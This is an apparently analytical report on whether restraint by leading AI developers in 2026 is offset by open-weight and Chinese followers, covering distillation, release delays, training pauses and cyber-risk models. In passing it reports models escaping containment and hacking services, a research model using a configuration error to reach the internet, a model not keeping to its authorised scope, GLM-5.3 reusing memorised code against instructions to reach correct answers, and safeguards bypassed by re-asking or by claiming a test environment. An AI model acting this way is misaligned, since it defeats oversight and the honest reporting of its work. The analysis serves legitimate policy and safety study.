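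| Leaders' choice | Capability first exists | Leaders release it | Followers reach it | Leaders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Release six months later | 0 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Research six months slower | 6 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Release 12 months later | 0 | 12 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Research 12 months slower | 12 | 12 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

A six-month delay sets the followers back six months in both cases, but only a later release nearly doubles the leaders' lead. Holding a model back for longer than 6.5 months does not delay the followers any further, because beyond that point they can reach the capability sooner on their own than by waiting for its release.

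ChinaTalk similarly expects that limits on computing power or automated AI research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. It expects that releasing models later would preserve the lead or even widen it.

Limiting computing power may set leaders back less than it sounds, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computation as the last. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, leaders that gave up half of theirs would lose about three months of their lead, and those that gave up three quarters would lose 6.5 months.

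A leader that withholds a model can still study its failures, use it to write code, and train smaller models on its outputs. In April 2026, Ho described the speed-up from using AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If the speed-up does grow, a leader withholding its best model could end up further ahead than the table shows.

The table leaves out the other kinds of drafting, and delaying a release does not prevent most of them. Researchers who change jobs still take their knowledge with them, and spies can still steal a model that is not on sale. News that a withheld model works may be enough to convince followers that its method is worth trying. The leaders also keep buying new training environments, which then become cheaper for everyone else. Slower research leaves fewer new methods to copy and probably fewer new environments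 to resell, so it could hold the followers back more than a release delay of the same length.

### Defences against distillation

Leaders have also tried to stop distillation while still selling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with Claude that it attributed to three Chinese developers, 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September it reported more than 180 million over five months, most of them from Alibaba.

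Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude recognises as distillation and refuses. It says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to Hindustan Times, they might cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

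Even a cut of this size may leave distillers with plenty of data. One percent of 180 million exchanges is 1.8 million, and 10 percent is 18 million, which is more than the February total. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to pass on much of R1's skill to smaller models, though those examples included R1's full reasoning.

Followers learn less from each exchange with a leading model when its reasoning is hidden, but they can still learn from it. *The Distillation Game* found that small models learned from summaries of the reasoning, though less than from the full version. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when trained on these reconstructions.

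Programming ability is particularly hard to protect from distillation. When Claude edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every step. A distiller can copy those steps and check the resulting code by running it. Chinese resellers also offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

The best evidence that the defences against distillation work is a November 2026 Reuters report that they had slowed Zhipu and Moonshot, two of the developers they target. The report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule, partly because of the defences. Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for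 the performance of Kimi K3, which it attributes to changes in the model's design.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of a chip shortage. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to this rented computing power completely.

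Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation soon affect post-training, which refines an existing model and produces the smaller updates between flagships. He thinks limits on computing power mainly affect pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities. If so, a delay to a flagship like GLM-5.5 may have more to do with chips than with safeguards, although Reuters' source said the safeguards had already contributed to the delay before the rule took effect.

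Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the gap could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. That would fit ChinaTalk's view that followers depend on the leaders, but the estimate also reflects the new limits on chips.

Distillers can also switch to a different leader. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta when data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to obtain. A leader that withholds its models alone may therefore do little to slow followers, who can learn from another leader's models. Even cooperation between some leaders may not prevent this. Google, one of the leaders Moonshot reportedly turned to, had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a joint effort against distillation by May, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*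 (2026).

### Could the followers manage alone?

Some researchers think Chinese developers would do well without the leaders' models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models are an efficient way to give a new model its first grasp of reasoning, but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Ho cites Nathan Lambert's related point that to reason well about many kinds of problems, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which copied answers can't replace. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert calls the impact of the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February very mixed.

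If distillation mainly makes up for a lack of good data, developers with other sources of good data could do without it. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* observes that the three companies Anthropic named in February, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, were all independent startups short of data. The data-shortage explanation became less convincing in September, when Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies.

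Chinese developers have also made important discoveries. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation and that other developers now use. Ho's colleagues estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

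A shortage of chips may encourage such discoveries because it gives developers more reason to look for ways to save computation. Ho notes that they also lose less when a risky idea fails in a small training run. A leader about to spend heavily on one run may prefer a method it already knows.

Ho and ChinaTalk doubt that this is enough to close the gap. Testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and leaders have more of it, so they can try more methods. Some methods also save more computation in larger training runs. When Chinese developers publish their discoveries, leaders can use them too. R1 came out after o1 had shown that reasoning models worked, so its low cost partly reflects drafting.

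Losing access to the leaders' models could make Chinese developers stronger in the long run. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff to stop distilling other companies' models. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, reported that he thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake the leaders. According to another report, he wanted to avoid American retaliation. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of the decision.

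His admission suggests that even a rich developer with many users benefits from distillation. It also shows that a company may accept slower progress to become independent. A pause by the leaders might push other Chinese developers to make the same choice, and the leaders would not be advancing in the meantime. But learning to work independently could take years, so this is a stronger objection to a long pause than to a six-month one.

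Chips limit how quickly Chinese developers could become independent. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems that use its processors, but China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

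### Where researchers and money would go

Leaders that slow their research might lose staff who want to work on the most capable models, and departing researchers would take unpublished methods with them. Investors might also prefer companies that are still moving quickly.

Few of the leaders' researchers would have a financial reason to join the fringe. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If only some of the leaders held back, their staff would probably get their best offers from the other leaders. If all the leaders cut research together, the fringe would become more attractive, especially to Chinese researchers, more of whom are already choosing to work in China.

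Based on the IFP's figures, if losing distillation sets followers back 6.5 months, they would need about four times as much computing power, relative to the leaders, to make up for it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so much of the money would have to come from investors or the Chinese government. Export controls would still limit the chips these companies could buy. American open-weight developers could spend new investment more freely.

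Climate economists describe a case called negative leakage, in which regulating one sector lowers emissions elsewhere. A power company that has to pay for its emissions may hire engineers and buy equipment to reduce them. If this draws workers and capital away from other industries, those industries produce and emit less. The effect depends on the regulated company using more workers and capital than before. If it instead shuts down plants and lays off workers, other industries can expand.

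Restraint in AI could work the same way. If a leader moves its capability researchers to safety work and hires more people to join them, the fringe will find it harder to recruit, and its progress may slow even if it never used the leader's models. If the leader dismisses those researchers instead, the fringe can hire some of them and learn what they know about building frontier models.

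## What happened when leading developers held back in 2026?

The most capable AI models stayed off the market, or their training stopped, on at least four occasions between April and November 2026. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight and smaller providers offset the restraint in any of these cases. Most lasted days or weeks, and they overlapped with new models and price cuts. When a leader withheld a capability, other leaders usually had something comparable well before open-weight developers did. Use of Chinese models grew very quickly in June, but most of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

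| What was held back | Who decided | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | From 7 April | Nine weeks for ordinary work, still in force for advanced hacking |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government | 12 June to 1 July | About 18 days |
| Some training of OpenAI's newest models | OpenAI | Summer, then 20 September to 1 October | 14 days, then 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | From September until a successor on 17 November | Two to seven weeks past the planned release |

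Anthropic did not choose the suspension of Fable 5, so it was not capability restraint. Because buyers still lost access, the suspension can indicate where a leading developer's customers go when its model becomes unavailable.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but offered it only through Project Glasswing, which lets invited organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) puts the eventual membership at about 200, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

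Outside testers confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A later version was the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

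The restriction ended after nine weeks for ordinary work. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but passes risky security requests to a safer model. Only approved organisations can use the underlying model's advanced hacking abilities.

Other leading developers soon had models with similar abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in UK AISI's tests the same month. By August, four closed models sold to the public had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to AISI and CAISI.

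By December, the leading models had advanced further. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a better-protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately included a route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

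AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, which ordinary customers can't do. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example in restricting access to hacking abilities. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, only to vetted security customers. Approved organisations therefore gained a second supplier, while everyone else still had to use models with safeguards or open-weight ones.

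### Did an open-weight model match Mythos Preview?

The answer depends on which part of an attack is tested. A hacker has to find a flaw, build a working exploit for it, and often combine several exploits to get through a network. Mythos Preview worried Anthropic because it could do all of this with little help.

The first reports that another model had matched Mythos came in June and were about Zhipu's GLM-5.2. They relied partly on a test by the security company Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The test covered only one kind of website flaw and did not include Mythos. Zhipu also claimed to match Mythos on other tests, but Sivesind notes that outsiders had not verified all its claims, partly because they often had no access to Mythos.

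In government tests in July, open-weight models were much worse at the later stages of an attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models at developing exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest tasks.

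The evidence is stronger for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at exploiting flaws. Lambert wrote in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". He also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used the model to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox.

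Independent measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag that, counted back from August, puts it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it followed a progression that began among closed models in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, which involved finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code memorized in training in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. High scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar software.

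Two later tests were more favourable to open-weight models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports on a November comparison of Chinese models with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, using websites built for the test so that no model could have seen them before. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes a test by the company Vals in which a DeepSeek model attacked simulated company networks and performed nearly as well as a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners.

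| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one kind of website flaw (Semgrep, June) | GLM-5.2: 39% | Claude Code: 32–37% |
| Building exploits for known flaws (UK AISI and CAISI, July) | GLM-5.2: 24%; Kimi K3: 32% | Top American models: 76% |
| Attack on a company network (UK AISI and CAISI, July) | GLM-5.2: 11 of 32 steps; Kimi K3: 17 | Top American models: 28.5 |
| Finding flaws in newly built websites (A Security, November) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93%; GLM-5.3: 86% | Best of five: 86% |
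| Attacks on simulated company networks (Vals, autumn) | DeepSeek: 73% | OpenAI's restricted model: 81% |

Mythos Preview is not named as the comparison model in any of these tests. The results suggest that open-weight models had caught up at finding some kinds of flaws by the autumn. The Vals result is the best sign that they were also getting close at carrying out whole attacks, but the models in that test were following multi-step instructions, and an easier test can hide differences between strong models. As of early December, no published test had shown an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview at building exploits or completing difficult attacks on its own.

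If Barry's lag holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, six to seven months after its release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports a similar timeline from Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang, who promised in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, is a plausible candidate for a match, but the only evidence is its score on a general index, which is a poor guide to hacking ability.

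It is also unclear whether the restriction slowed the followers. If keeping Mythos Preview private had deprived them of something important, they should have fallen further behind in hacking. But GLM-5.3's lag was within the range AISI had measured for 2025, before the restriction. Followers could also learn from GPT-5.5 and, starting in June, Fable 5. A better test would run Mythos Preview and each new open-weight model on the same tasks, and would need records of which leaders' outputs the followers had trained on.

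One follower may have copied the restraint. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it gave access only to selected security partners and published the weights some weeks later. Anthropic's example may have influenced this decision, but so may the Chinese government. Reuters had reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models.

Usage figures can't show the offset rate for Mythos Preview because the public had never been able to buy it. Anthropic could help estimate the rate by disclosing how many organisations it refused access and asking them which models they used instead.

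### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The government cited a reported way around the safeguards and concerns about foreign access to a model capable of hacking. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer but kept its other models available, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026).

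About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts its suspension as 19 days. Cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's were to restore Fable 5 slightly later.

The timing was good for Zhipu, which released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the suspension began, according to Sivesind. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the attention the model attracted the following weekend. It rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at long, multi-step tasks and cost about half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But Zhipu must have trained it before anyone knew about the order, so the release was a continuation of work already under way.

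Other leading developers were not entirely free to offer a substitute. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 customers could still use GPT-5.5 or return to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Earlier releases suggest that many would have chosen Opus 4.8, since most users of a new Claude model had come from its predecessor.

The available usage figures are monthly. In May, customers of the OpenRouter marketplace used the top Chinese and American developers' models about equally. Hindustan Times reports that in June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled. These figures imply that the Chinese share of the two groups' combined use rose from about 50 percent in May to about 64 percent in June, the month of the suspension.

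The suspension can't account for most of this apparently large offset. Chinese models gained 200 units. If all of this had been work diverted from Fable 5 over 18 days, Fable 5 would have been losing about 11 units a day. All the top American models together sold only about three units a day in May, so Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, would have needed to be on course for more than three times their combined use.

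The same figures are also consistent with a substantial offset. Suppose Fable 5 would have attracted a fifth as much use as all the American models had in May, and half of that use moved to Chinese models during the suspension. The Chinese developers would have gained about 6 units, or 2 percent of their June total. That gain would be too small to detect in the monthly figures, even though rivals would have picked up half of the use Fable 5 lost.

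The weeks after the suspension are no easier to interpret. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more widely, and Anthropic extended paying subscribers' full access to Fable 5 until 12 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes. Four days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Any customers who returned to Anthropic in early July might therefore have done so partly because of the temporary offer, and any who left later might have done so because of Kimi K3.

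Some effects of the suspension may have outlasted it. Hindustan Times reports that it led many companies to examine their dependence on a single developer and to try open-weight models, which several providers can host. Mozilla's chief technologist called it a "shot across the bow", though Mozilla has an interest in the shift because it promotes open models. Companies that want protection from another sudden order might react less to a voluntary limit that a leading developer announces in advance.

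Daily records from OpenRouter could give a much better estimate if researchers compared apps that had adopted Fable 5 before 12 June with similar apps that had not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the adopters were sending 50 units of work a day to Fable 5. During the suspension, their use of open-weight models rises from 100 to 160 units a day, while the other apps' use rises from 100 to 140. GLM-5.2 and falling prices affect both groups, so the additional 20 units are probably due to the suspension. The diversion ratio from Fable 5 to open-weight models is then 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent.

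The return of Fable 5 allows a second check. If the suspension caused the difference, the adopters' use of open-weight models should drop back after 1 July, except where companies kept their new supplier. Fradkin's study of 2025 releases used daily OpenRouter records, so the necessary data probably exist, but they would leave out most large companies, which buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud service.

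### Pauses in training

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the escaped models also hacked four other services. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, to give itself time to strengthen its monitoring and security. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

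The second pause at OpenAI covered more of its work. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models or using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access.

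Neither pause took a product off the market, so no customer had to find another provider. If rivals gained business in those weeks, it was probably because of their own releases and prices.

The pauses were also too short to change a rival's training plans much, since training a new model takes perhaps three months. Axios reported on GLM-5.3 four days before OpenAI announced the August pause, so the model can't have been a response to it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 11 weeks after the announcement, so its developer must have made most decisions about its training before then. OpenAI publicly confirmed the end of the September pause on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A rival that decided to spend more because of either pause might not see results until 2027.

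By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its launch in November. The 31-day drop is close to the 25-day total of OpenAI's two pauses, but that doesn't by itself show that the pauses contributed to it.

This is probably a coincidence. Flagship open-weight models had usually been two to six months behind at launch, so both figures are within the normal range. The 64 days are also counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, at the start of September, which OpenAI's September pause could not have delayed. The measure covers only public models, so it would not show a slowdown in research that had not yet affected any release.

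Axios contrasts the American developers that slowed their releases with the Chinese developers that were "forging ahead". This describes Chinese developers continuing their work in the summer of 2026. To find out whether anyone sped up, researchers would need rivals' training schedules and budgets from before and after each announcement. Records of how OpenAI used the chips freed by the pause would also help, since a company that moves them to other capability research loses less time than the length of the pause suggests.

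### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers missed an upgrade but still had the existing model.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, between 17 and 47 days earlier. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI classed the hacking risk of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", and that it was the company's first public model rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI development. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra thus did little to delay the public release of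 very capable successors.

Anthropic was the most likely to gain customers in the meantime. Its Claude Fable 5.2 was on sale by 17 November and still led Raschka's index on 3 December, after GPT-6.2 Astra had come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the main open-weight release during the gap, only matched a closed model from early September, so it was probably not a full substitute for OpenAI's next flagship. It may still have been good enough for customers who wanted a cheaper model.

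There are no public figures on how use changed in these weeks, and a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because OpenAI cut its prices. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 20 percent less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the new model also does better on one test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. A recovery in OpenAI's sales after 17 November could be due to the lower cost, the better model or both.

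The dominant-firm model, in which the fringe expands when prices rise, may not describe such a short episode. OpenAI's prices did not visibly rise while it held GPT-6.1 Astra back, and then they fell. They might have fallen sooner without the restraint, but buyers would not have noticed the delay, and other providers would have had little reason to expand.

The next time OpenAI releases a model in stages, it could measure how far other providers offset the effect of withholding an upgrade. It could choose at random which business customers get the model first, then compare their total spending on AI, including what they pay to rivals, with that of customers still waiting.

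## Which risks fall even if other providers fill the gap?

Restraint can make AI safer even if other providers win every customer the leaders turn away. When the leaders slow their research, the risk from the most advanced system falls, because the providers that gain the customers are still behind. Withholding a model does much less against attackers who can manage with an older one, and it can increase the risk if they switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A delay of a few months helps if defenders use it, but in 2026 they found software flaws much faster than they fixed them.

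### Three kinds of harm

Some harms grow with total use. If criminals use AI to write twice as many fraudulent messages, roughly twice as many people will fall for one. For these harms, the effect of a leading developer's restraint depends directly on how much of the withheld service other providers replace.

Other harms, such as a biological attack, become possible once dangerous people can obtain any model above a certain capability threshold. If a leading developer withholds such a model, these people have to wait until another developer's model reaches the threshold, so withholding delays the harm by no more than that developer's lag.

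Open-weight models sometimes barely lag behind the leading closed ones. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If models become dangerous at that level, withholding the closed model would have provided almost no protection.

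A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available. The comparison can also mislead, because small increases in risk add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. If every developer compares its model only with the best one available, a series of releases can cross a dangerous threshold without any single release appearing to matter.

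The most advanced system can also do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), OpenAI's investigation traced the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model. Keeping that model off the market did not prevent the attack, but slower research or better containment might have. The containment weaknesses OpenAI repaired during the September pause reduced this kind of risk regardless of what its competitors were selling. The shared danger in the race models is mostly this kind of risk.

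The table assumes that the leaders hold back for 12 months, other providers replace all the lost services, and the nearest follower stays seven months behind the leaders' original schedule.

| Harm | If leaders withhold finished models | If leaders slow their research |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with total use | No reduction if substitutes are equally harmful | No reduction if substitutes are equally harmful |
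| Begins when an accessible model passes a threshold | Begins seven months later | Begins seven months later |
| Comes from the most advanced system anywhere | No reduction | Begins seven months later |

Cyberattacks can belong in any of the three rows. The risk from routine phishing grows with use, the risk from a new ability to break into hospital networks begins at a threshold, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory may be a system nobody else has.

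### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey's model asks who has to wait when a developer withholds a finished model that is useful for both attack and defence. It has three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distill it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one.
- Opportunistic attackers misuse AI only if it is easy to get.
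- Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software, often with little money.

Sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a constant rate:

share with a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

In the baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers have a substitute, compared with 50 percent of defenders. Withholding the model has therefore delayed defenders more than the attackers it was most meant to stop. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to the 39 percent of sophisticated attackers and 50 percent of defenders who still lack a substitute after a year.

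This argument for release leaves out the opportunistic attackers. Hardly any of them would have found a substitute, so release gives nearly all of them a capability they would otherwise lack. Attackers may also get more out of the model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Release then raises the attackers' expected capability after a year by 0.68 units, slightly more than the 0.61 it adds for defenders.

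These rates are assumptions, and Commey lists both waiting times among six quantities that nobody has measured. If defenders found substitutes faster, at a rate of 1.5 a year compared with 0.2 for sophisticated attackers, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

The model also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. That fits theft and distillation, but a comparable open-weight model becomes available to all three groups at once when it is published. After that, withholding the leader's own model no longer keeps the capability from opportunistic attackers who can run or rent the substitute, though it may still deprive defenders of a better tool.

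### Four ways to release a model

Commey scores four policies by their benefits minus their harms over time, so a higher score is better. All the scores are negative in the baseline. The third column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs in which each policy scores highest.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it is best | When it tends to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
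| Controlled access through the developer | −1.46 | 18% | Severe opportunistic misuse, and sophisticated attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% | Fairly high opportunistic misuse |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.11 | 44% | Moderate opportunistic misuse |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.96 | 7% | Very little opportunistic misuse |

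Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though users can remove them. The baseline assumes that they stop no sophisticated attackers, deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, and make defenders 13 percent less effective.

The shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins in 8 percent of combinations if the inputs vary less and in 32 percent if they vary more. Its share is 25 percent when sophisticated attackers' relative speed in finding substitutes is in the slowest quarter of its range, and 13 percent when it is in the fastest. Its share rises from about 3 percent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38 percent in the highest. The number of casual attackers kept out therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the sophisticated ones.

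The baseline result is also close, with giving defenders the model first beating immediate release with safeguards by only 0.05 points. The best head start is 1.72 years, near the two-year maximum that Commey allows, and he warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation. It is also much longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leaders.

### Is the substitute more dangerous?

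A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone, which nobody can do once a model's weights are on other people's machines.

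A company that hosts an open-weight model can also monitor its customers, but they can move to another host or run the model themselves. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model decline harmful requests. They may not need to undo it. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

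Hacking with open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. At those prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

Because of these differences, harm could rise even if only some requests move to other providers. Suppose users send a leader's model 100 harmful requests, its safeguards stop 90, and the other 10 succeed. The leader then withdraws the model, and 29 of the 100 requests move to an open-weight model without effective safeguards. If that model is weaker and succeeds only half the time, about 15 requests succeed instead of 10.

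However, the people behind the 90 blocked requests already had a reason to try the open-weight model. If everyone willing to switch had done so before the withdrawal, the withdrawal affects only the 10 requests that used to succeed. Even if all 10 move to the open-weight model, only five succeed, and harm from these requests falls by half. Withdrawal is therefore most likely to increase harm if it leads people to models without safeguards that they would not otherwise have tried.

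Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company. The hackers apparently persuaded the models that they were working in harmless test environments. The more often such tricks work, the less the danger grows when attackers switch to open-weight models.

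Ordinary customers may face a different risk if they switch to a less reliable model. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. A business that gave such a model control of its systems might have more accidents. But Irregular's finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 breaks instructions more often than leading developers' models, which have themselves caused serious incidents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

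### What open weights do for defenders

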